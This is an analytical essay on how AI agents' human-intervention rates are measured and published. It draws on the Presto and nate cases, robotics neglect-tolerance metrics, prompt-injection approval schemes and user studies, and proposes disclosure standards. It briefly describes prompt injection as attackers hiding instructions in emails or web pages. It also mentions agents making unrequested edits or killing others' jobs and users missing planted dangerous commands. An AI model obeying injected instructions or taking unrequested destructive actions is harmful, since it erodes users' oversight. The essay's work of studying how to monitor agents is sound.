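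Other companies have faced penalties for false claims about AI. Two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid $225,000 and $175,000 in 2024 to settle SEC findings that they had advertised AI they did not have. The former chief executive of Kubient, whom the SEC accused of fabricating results for an AI fraud detector, pleaded guilty to criminal charges and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. Quinn Emanuel considers Saniger's case the first of this kind to proceed toward trial, so it may be the first to show how a court treats a disputed automation rate.

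In *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026), Debevoise advises companies that publish such rates to ensure that their statements about automation are accurate, substantiated and consistent with internal facts. Presto could have met that standard by comparing its investor presentations with its executives' messages.

### Naming everyone who could intervene

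Anyone publishing an intervention rate should name every group of people who could have intervened and specify which of them the rate counts. Counting another group can only lower the share of tasks completed without help, or leave it unchanged. The share completed without help from one group is therefore an upper limit on the share completed without help from anyone. If the publisher does not mention the other groups, readers cannot tell how much lower the true share is.

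For a drive-through agent, the list would include the customer, the restaurant's staff, the vendor's employees and any contractors. For a robotaxi, it would include remote assistants. For a coding agent, the publisher should also disclose any automated reviewer that has replaced a human approver. Nothing in the Presto or nate cases suggests that Anthropic, OpenAI or the self-driving car companies disguise human work as automation, but their readers still need the list to know what a low intervention rate does not count.

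An outsider could have exposed Presto's gap by asking what percentage of orders a person had helped to complete, no matter who employed that person. An investor asked nate nearly that question and allegedly got a false answer, so it would have been better to ask for records as well, especially bills for contract labour. Suppose that an app receives 10,000 orders a day and that a person needs five minutes to complete one. If software handles 95% of them, people have to complete 500, which takes about 42 hours, or five full-time shifts. If software handles none, people need about 833 hours, or 104 shifts. A company that claims 95% automation but pays for 104 shifts a day would need to explain the difference.

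Test purchases could also have helped, but only if nate did not know who was making them. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors so that staff could promptly complete those people's orders by hand. An investor could have timed orders from an account that nate could not connect to the fund. Saniger had allegedly told one fund that processing took 10 seconds on average, and manual processing took substantially longer. Slow orders would have contradicted him, although fast ones would not have proved that no person was involved.

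The most decisive test would have been to ask the company to log out its off-site workers for an hour while the software kept running. At a restaurant using Presto's original version, the staff would then have had to take every order themselves.

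## Measures that separate the agent's need for help from the user's attention

Presto's off-site workers entered orders because the software couldn't, so logging them out would have shown how much the software depended on them. Users of coding agents have more discretion over when to intervene. They may let a bad edit through because they are reading email, or stop a good one because they misread it. An intervention rate therefore reflects both how often the agent needs stopping and how often its user notices, and separating the two requires at least one more measurement.

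### Two agents and their intervention rates

A simple model makes the problem clear. It is an illustration and comes from no published study. Let *q* be the share of an agent's actions that ought to be stopped, *s* the chance that the user stops such an action, and *u* the chance that she stops an action that is fine. The number of interventions per action, *r*, is then:

*r* = *q* × *s* + (1 − *q*) × *u*

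Suppose agent A has an attentive user and agent B has an inattentive one who stops 13.6% of bad actions, the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers refused a planted dangerous command.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that ought to be stopped (*q*) | 2% | 10% |
| Chance of stopping a bad action (*s*) | 90% | 13.6% |
| Chance of stopping a good action (*u*) | 1% | 0.5% |
| Intervention rate (*r*) | 2.78% | 1.81% |
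| Actions that are bad and go through | 0.2% | 8.64% |
| Interventions that were justified | 65% | 75% |

B looks more autonomous by intervention rate, since its user steps in about a third less often than A's. But B's user misses 43 times as many bad actions. Asking users why they intervened would not expose the problem, because B's user is right more often than A's when she steps in.

The rate alone doesn't determine *q* because the equation has three unknowns. If a user stopped 1.81% of actions at random, *s* and *u* would both be 1.81%, and so would the intervention rate, whether the agent was always right or always wrong. Changes in the rate are also ambiguous. When *u* is close to zero, *r* is roughly *q* × *s*, so halving either the number of mistakes the agent makes or the share of them the user catches would halve the rate.

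The model leaves out many things, including that users catch some kinds of mistake more easily than others and that several harmless edits can add up to a bad design. The value of *q* also depends on what the user wants, not just on the agent. The invoice edit on the booking website was wrong only because the programmer had not asked for it.

### Two ways to find the missing number

One way to find *q* is to plant actions whose quality the tester already knows. Planted bad actions reveal *s*, planted good ones reveal *u*, and the formula can then be rearranged:

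*q* = (*r* − *u*) / (*s* − *u*)

For agent B, that is (1.81 − 0.5) / (13.6 − 0.5), or 10%. The calculation has the same form as the Rogan–Gladen correction for classifier errors, and when users catch few bad actions, small errors in its inputs can change the result substantially. If B's user stopped 1% of good actions but the tester estimated 0.5%, the tester would put *q* at 10% when it was 6.4%.

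The answer also depends on which mistakes the tester plants. A command that wipes a disk is easier to spot than a subtly wrong date format, and a company could raise its score by planting only obvious mistakes. Anthropic's experiment gives only *s*, and only for dangerous commands.

The other way is for experts to audit a random sample of the actions that nobody stopped. Among 500 such actions from each agent, they would find on average one bad action by A and 44 by B, easily enough to tell the two apart. If they also judged a sample of the interventions, they could add the bad actions that B's user stopped (1.36% of all actions) to those she missed (8.64%) and get B's full rate of bad actions, 10%, without planting anything. The result depends on the auditors' skill, though, and some faulty code looks fine until it runs with real data.

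Standard definitions make either step seem unnecessary. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) defines the human intervention rate as how often a supervisor "must step in" to approve, correct or undo something. A log shows when the supervisor did step in, which matches when she had to only if she never misses a problem and never raises a false alarm. The survey also lists a policy violation rate, which counts unsafe tool use, data leaks and disallowed content. If software checks every action against a written policy, that rate estimates *q* for policy violations without relying on anyone's attention. Lassiter and Bent likewise list both rates as measures of safety. Publishing the two rates together could reveal an agent like B, if the policy covers the kind of bad actions it takes.

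### How long a robot can be left alone

Roboticists faced this problem more than 20 years ago, when they wanted to know how many robots one person could manage. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) proposed measuring a robot's autonomy by its neglect tolerance, meaning how its effectiveness declines while the user ignores it. Its neglect time is how long the user can ignore it before its effectiveness drops below an acceptable level. The paper's example is a robot that travels in whatever compass direction the user sets and stops when it reaches a tree or a rock.

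They combined neglect time with interaction effort, which is roughly the time it takes to give the robot its next instructions:

attention demand = interaction effort / (interaction effort + neglect time)

A robot that needs one minute of instruction for every nine minutes of work takes up 10% of its user's time. In theory she could run ten of them, a number that Olsen and Goodrich call the fan-out. She would manage fewer in practice, because choosing which robot to help and recalling what it was doing take longer with more robots.

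Olsen and Goodrich describe two ways to measure neglect time. An experimenter can put the robot in a random place, give it a random goal and time how long it keeps making progress. Nobody intervenes, so the result depends only on the robot and the difficulty of the task. The experimenter can also observe real use and time the gap between one instruction and the next, or between an instruction and the moment the robot stops being effective. This second method includes cases where a user sees the robot heading for a dead end before the robot detects any problem. But they found that users who don't trust a robot intervene much sooner. If the user of the robot with a nine-minute neglect time checks on it after four minutes, its attention demand doubles to 20% and its fan-out falls to five, even though the robot itself is no worse.

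Anthropic's turn durations for Claude Code resemble the second kind of measurement, because a turn can end when the user interrupts. To take the first kind, a tester would give the agent a set of jobs, let no one step in, and record when its work stopped being worth keeping. Taking both measurements on the same jobs would test Anthropic's "deployment overhang" much better than comparing turn durations with METR's results. If the agent worked well alone for an hour but users typically stopped it after ten minutes, they would be withholding autonomy that it could handle.

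Slowing the robot down lengthens its neglect time, so Olsen and Goodrich also want a measure of how well the robot does the task.

Neither kind of measurement shows how much effort a user spends watching without acting. In *Measuring the Intelligence of a Robot and its Interface*, Crandall and Goodrich addressed this by giving people a second task. In one such experiment, people did mental arithmetic while driving a robot by remote control, and they got through many more problems with the more autonomous of two control schemes. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) later used neglect tolerance to study how people could use the time a robot leaves free, including by running more robots.

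The same method would also work for coding agents. Two programmers may each interrupt an agent once an hour, but if the first can write a report in the meantime and the second has to watch every command, the first has the more autonomous agent. A tester would also have to plant errors to check that the programmer is still supervising the agent, because she could write more of her report by ignoring it.

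Mean time between interventions is simpler to calculate, as the operating time divided by the number of interventions. Vehicle testers use it, along with mean distance between interventions, to track a system over months. It resembles the mean time between failures that engineers calculate for machines, except that an intervention requires somebody to act, while a machine can fail unobserved. At 100 actions an hour, agent A would average 22 minutes between interventions and agent B 33 minutes, so B wrongly scores better on this measure too.

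*Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction* (Steinfeld, Fong and colleagues, 2006) classes interventions per unit of time as a measure of effort or workload in navigation. For autonomy it recommends neglect tolerance, but warns that this measure combines the effects of the task, the robot, the interface and the user, and so can't show why a robot needs attention. It also suggests recording how often the robot asks for help, how often the operator does, and how many of the robot's interruptions the operator considers non-critical. Publishers of figures on AI agents could adopt all of these measures, but most report only the kind of number that the paper uses for workload.

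### Replacing the user with a rule

Researchers can also remove the user's attention from the count by deciding in advance when the agent must ask. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) did this in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* for agents exposed to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. Their software labels data as trusted or untrusted and tracks where it goes. An agent may take a consequential action without approval if only trusted data influenced the decision, or if it is sending data to people who are already allowed to read it. Any other consequential action needs a person's approval.

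Researchers have proposed two measures. The *human-in-the-loop load* is the total number of approvals needed across the tasks the agent completes. The task completion rate, *TCR@k*, is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with no more than *k* approvals each, so TCR@0 is the share it completes with no help. The researchers assume that a person would approve every request on a successful task, and no real user takes part.

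They tested four designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks, and ran each experiment five times. With GPT-5 as the underlying model, the averages were:

| Design | Load | TCR@0 | TCR@1 | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic: asks before every consequential action | 52.0 | 35.1% | 63.2% | 72.3% |
| Basic-IFC: the same agent, with the labels and rules | 40.4 | 43.4% | 66.2% | 72.3% |
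| FIDES: also hides untrusted data from the planning model | 41.3 | 57.1% | 72.7% | 78.9% |
| Prudentia: also knows the rules and plans around them | 7.3 | 72.7% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

The first two rows describe the same agent and differ only in when it has to ask for approval. That change reduces the number of approvals by 22% and raises the share of tasks completed without help by eight percentage points. So these measures remove the user's influence but still depend on the product's settings.

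TCR@k is the better of the two measures. Basic-IFC and FIDES have almost the same load, but FIDES finishes many more tasks by itself because its approvals are concentrated in fewer tasks. The load also doesn't account for failed tasks, which TCR@k counts against the agent, so it can make a weak agent look better than it is. FIDES on the older model GPT-4o had a load of 7.8, close to Prudentia's 7.3 on GPT-5, but it completed only 56.3% of tasks, compared with Prudentia's 80.0%.

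Prudentia can also lower its intervention count by asking a broader question. If an email lists ten jobs that each need approval, Prudentia can ask the user to vouch for the whole email and then do all ten. This counts as one intervention instead of ten, but the user has taken responsibility for just as much, and she may have checked less if she only skimmed the email.

These measures don't estimate *q*. The researchers counted approvals in runs without attacks, so the requests were for actions that a person should have allowed. The rules also cover only security, and Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't replace human review for other errors, such as a misread request. The edit to the invoice code would have needed no approval if the agent had read only trusted files. The security results also assume that a person would review and stop any harmful request, although the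 researchers cite evidence that people stop reading prompts. This assumption matters most for Basic, which sends people the most requests.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular LLM Agents*, propose a related measure for agents that design molecules and run laboratory experiments. Their mandatory human-intervention rate divides the number of decisions that must pass through a person by the total number of decisions:

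*R*<sub>H</sub> = *N*<sub>gate</sub> / *N*<sub>decision</sub>

A loop-completion rate accompanies the rate of required approvals, which makes sense because an agent that never has to ask for approval is little use if it doesn't finish the experiment. A chemist's attention does not affect the approval rate, because a required approval counts however carefully she reads it. But the rate leaves out the times she stops the robot on her own initiative. It also depends on what counts as a decision. Four required approvals among 20 decisions make a rate of 20%, but if the log splits each decision in two, the rate drops to 10%.

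Cihon et al. look for required approvals in the agent's code. They studied ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework with a setting for whether an agent asks for human input at every step, only about when to stop, or never. Three researchers inspected each application and rated it as lower, middle or higher in autonomy on five attributes, including human involvement. They rated seven of the ten as higher in autonomy on that attribute.

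The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 (zero is chance agreement and one is perfect agreement). Kappa was 0.65 for human involvement but only 0.30 for what actions an agent could take, partly because developers can add tools from outside the framework. Cihon et al. also ask how to compare an agent that needs approval after every mouse click with one that needs it only after trying several ways of finding information. The answer is not obvious, and their three categories don't provide one.

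Code inspection gives no information about *q*, but it can show where *s* is unlikely to be high. If the code never pauses for a person and doesn't show her what the agent is doing, she is unlikely to stop a bad action in time. Cihon et al. found that most developers kept AutoGen's default oversight settings, so the framework's designers had in effect chosen the level of supervision for many products built with it.

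### One web agent, twenty users

To find out how much users themselves affect an intervention rate, researchers can keep the agent and the tasks the same. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, asked 20 people to complete ten standard web tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for under $2,000, and ten of their own choosing. Everyone used the same browser agent, running on GPT-4o, and could pause it or take over at any time. The researchers describe each user with four measures:

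- *Frequency* is the number of times the user took control, divided by all actions.
- *Intensity* is the number of human actions divided by the number of agent actions.
- *Position* is how far through the task the human actions came, on average.
- *Handback rate* is the share of interventions after which the agent acted again.

Suppose a task takes ten actions, and the user performs the fifth, sixth, ninth and tenth. She intervenes twice, so the frequency is 0.2. The intensity is 4/6, or 0.67, and the average position is 0.75. She returns control after one of the two interventions, so the handback rate is 50%.

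Handback, meaning whether the user returns control to the agent after intervening, is the most useful addition to an ordinary intervention rate. The rate counts one intervention whether a user fixes one click and lets the agent continue or gives up on it and finishes the task herself. The agent remains fairly autonomous in the first case but does no further work in the second.

Guo and colleagues used an algorithm to sort the users into four groups. "Hands-off" users never intervened. "Takeover" users intervened rarely and late, and tended to keep control. "Hands-on" users intervened often and regularly swapped control with the agent. "Collaborative" users stepped in selectively, earlier in the task, and consistently handed control back. A company that tested this agent only on hands-off users could report an intervention rate of zero.

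The study is good evidence that users differ, but it does not show exactly how much. It fixed the number of groups at four, so the algorithm would have found four however people behaved. Half the tasks were the users' own, so some differences may come from the work they chose. Participants could try a task up to three times and submit the attempt they preferred, which may have hidden failures. The paper's figures for human actions are also inconsistent, with a total of 1,476 in one place and averages that imply about 500 in another. Overall intensity could therefore be anywhere from about 19% to 54%.

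The researchers also trained models to predict when a user would intervene. Their best model classified 85.3% of steps correctly, the same accuracy as always predicting no intervention. Half of its warnings were correct, but it caught only 22% of interventions, even with the screen and the task history as input. This is what one would expect if many interventions depend on the user.

They then used such predictions to decide when the agent should ask for help. Sixteen people rated the new version 36.8% higher, on average, than the original group had rated the earlier one. The underlying agent was the same, so the researchers attribute the gain to better-timed questions. But twelve of the sixteen had never used the earlier version, so part of the gain may reflect differences between the two groups of raters.

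### Interventions that improve the agent

Some interventions help only with the task at hand, while others permanently change how the agent works. *MatHarness* (2026), a paper on agents for computational materials science, separates the two:

*H* = *H*<sub>cap</sub> + *H*<sub>run</sub>

*H*<sub>cap</sub> counts one-time fixes that the researchers turned into reusable instructions, such as a rule that stops the agent from killing other people's jobs on a shared computer. *H*<sub>run</sub> counts the help that each new run still needs, which the paper treats as the true measure of continuous autonomy. With 30 one-time fixes and two further interventions in each run, the average per run would be 32 interventions after one run, five after ten and 2.3 after a hundred.

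Leaving out one-time fixes is reasonable if the agent will repeat similar work many times. But new kinds of work bring new problems, and the developers decide which fixes count as one-time. Olsen and Goodrich, writing about robots, instead regarded re-engineering as a form of interaction that takes tremendous effort. They warned that the time a robot runs well by itself can be a small fraction of the time people spend working on it. Publishing figures with and without one-time fixes would let readers decide which applies to their own use.

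*HERA* (2026), an assessment of an agent that measures quantum devices, avoids having to classify messages by counting every one the operator sends after granting the agent autonomy as an intervention, however minor. The paper lists them all, including those sent after the agent has reached its conclusion, so a reader who thinks some were trivial can remove them and recalculate. It also distinguishes active time, which excludes standby, from total elapsed time.

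A company couldn't publish such a list for millions of coding sessions, but it could publish one for a few hundred sessions whose users agreed to it, alongside the overall rate.

### What a public figure should carry

A publisher who wants readers to learn something about autonomy from an intervention rate should provide nine things with it:

| What to publish | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The definition of an intervention, and who could have made one | Pressing Esc, refusing a prompt and sending a message mid-turn may or may not count |
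| The denominator, with raw counts | Readers can convert between sessions, turns and actions |
| Permission settings, with the share of sessions and the rate under each | A new default can change the rate overnight |
| Results for a fixed group of users over time | Otherwise the rate can change because people join or leave |
| The mix of tasks, with rates by type and difficulty | Harder work needs more help |
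| How often the agent stopped itself | Questions and requests for approval can replace interruptions |
| Corrections made later | Users often complain, or fix the work themselves, after the agent has finished |
| Outcomes, judged by something other than the user's silence | A user who misses a mistake doesn't object to it |
| Results of planted-error tests, with the errors used | They measure how much users catch |

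The first six items mainly make comparisons fair. They would prevent a company from presenting a new default setting or a change of customers as progress, but agent B could still rank above agent A even if all six were fully disclosed. Measuring later corrections would help if B's user eventually discovered the damage. Only the last two items can reveal mistakes that she never notices, so a publisher that can make just one improvement beyond a clear definition should audit outcomes or plant errors. In self-driving, crash rates already serve as the outcome measure.

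A planted-error test should include harmless actions as well as bad ones. It should also use the product's real interface and settings, since the same person may catch an error at an approval prompt but miss it in a long log.

### Cost, privacy and commercial secrecy

Cost is a weak objection for large companies. They already hold the counts, and breaking them down by permission setting or following one group of accounts takes analysis rather than new data. Tests with people are more expensive, but they don't have to be as large as Anthropic's, which used 1,053 testers. If the true catch rate is about 13.6%, the number of people needed to measure it to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, is:

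1.96² × 0.136 × 0.864 / 0.05² ≈ 180

That assumes one planted error per person, and a company would need more people to compare different settings or kinds of mistake. A small developer might reasonably find this too expensive and publish only the definition, the counts and the settings.

Privacy is a more serious concern, because prompts and code can contain personal information and business secrets, but it is only a small obstacle to publishing totals. Anthropic's June study of Claude Code used a method designed to preserve privacy, and its February study left out groups of activity that involved too few customers. Audits are harder to reconcile with privacy because somebody has to read what the agent did. Companies could audit sessions from their own staff or from volunteers. Neither group would represent all users, but a biased estimate of missed mistakes is more informative than none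 if the publisher explains where it came from.

Companies also have legitimate commercial secrets. Competitors could use a detailed breakdown of tasks to see which markets are growing, and data on a fixed group of accounts to see how many customers leave. Companies could protect some of this information by publishing percentages instead of totals, and an outside auditor could check the rest under a confidentiality agreement. But secrecy can also hide what investors or customers need to know, as it allegedly did at nate. A company that considers its data too sensitive to explain can choose not to advertise its intervention rate.

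### Should regulators require particular forms of oversight?

Anthropic argues that it is too early for rules prescribing how people must supervise agents. Its main example is a requirement that a human approve every action, which it expects to create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It would prefer regulators to focus on whether people are "in a position to effectively monitor and intervene".

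The case against requiring approval for every action is strong, because a stricter rule could give weaker protection. Suppose a session has 100 actions, two of which are bad. If the user must approve all 100 and refuses 13.6% of the bad ones, she stops 0.27 bad actions on average. Suppose instead that she must approve only the five riskiest, which include one of the bad actions, and that she refuses bad actions 60% of the time because she has so few to read. She then stops 0.6 on average, more than twice as many, even though she never sees the other bad action. The 60% is invented, and nobody has shown that fewer prompts would improve her refusal rate that much.

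It also shows that regulators could require approval for a short list of actions, such as irreversible payments, rather than for every action or none. Anthropic's argument is less persuasive against a rule like that, and the company recommends that users review changes to high-stakes infrastructure.

The evidence for relying on users to monitor agents is weaker than the evidence against requiring them to approve every action. Anthropic infers from experienced users' interruptions that they are actively monitoring, but it did not measure how many bad actions they caught. Anthropic also has a financial interest in the conclusion, since it sells the agents that approval requirements would slow down. A test that planted errors and measured how many of them users caught while monitoring under auto-approve would be more convincing.

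Such a test would also let regulators apply the standard Anthropic prefers. They could require a company to report what share of planted errors its users stop, and how quickly, while letting the company decide whether prompts, alerts or a better display work best. Steinfeld and colleagues' *intervention response time*, the delay between a robot's problem and the operator's action, would complement this test. If an agent deletes a database in two seconds and its user needs ten seconds to understand the alert, she is not in a position to intervene.

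The right rule may also differ between professions. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can run it, compare versions and review it before release. In fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it, Anthropic expects the move from approval to monitoring to be slower or to take a different form. A programmer can see from a failed test that something is wrong, but a lawyer may have to read the cases an agent cites to tell whether its argument holds.
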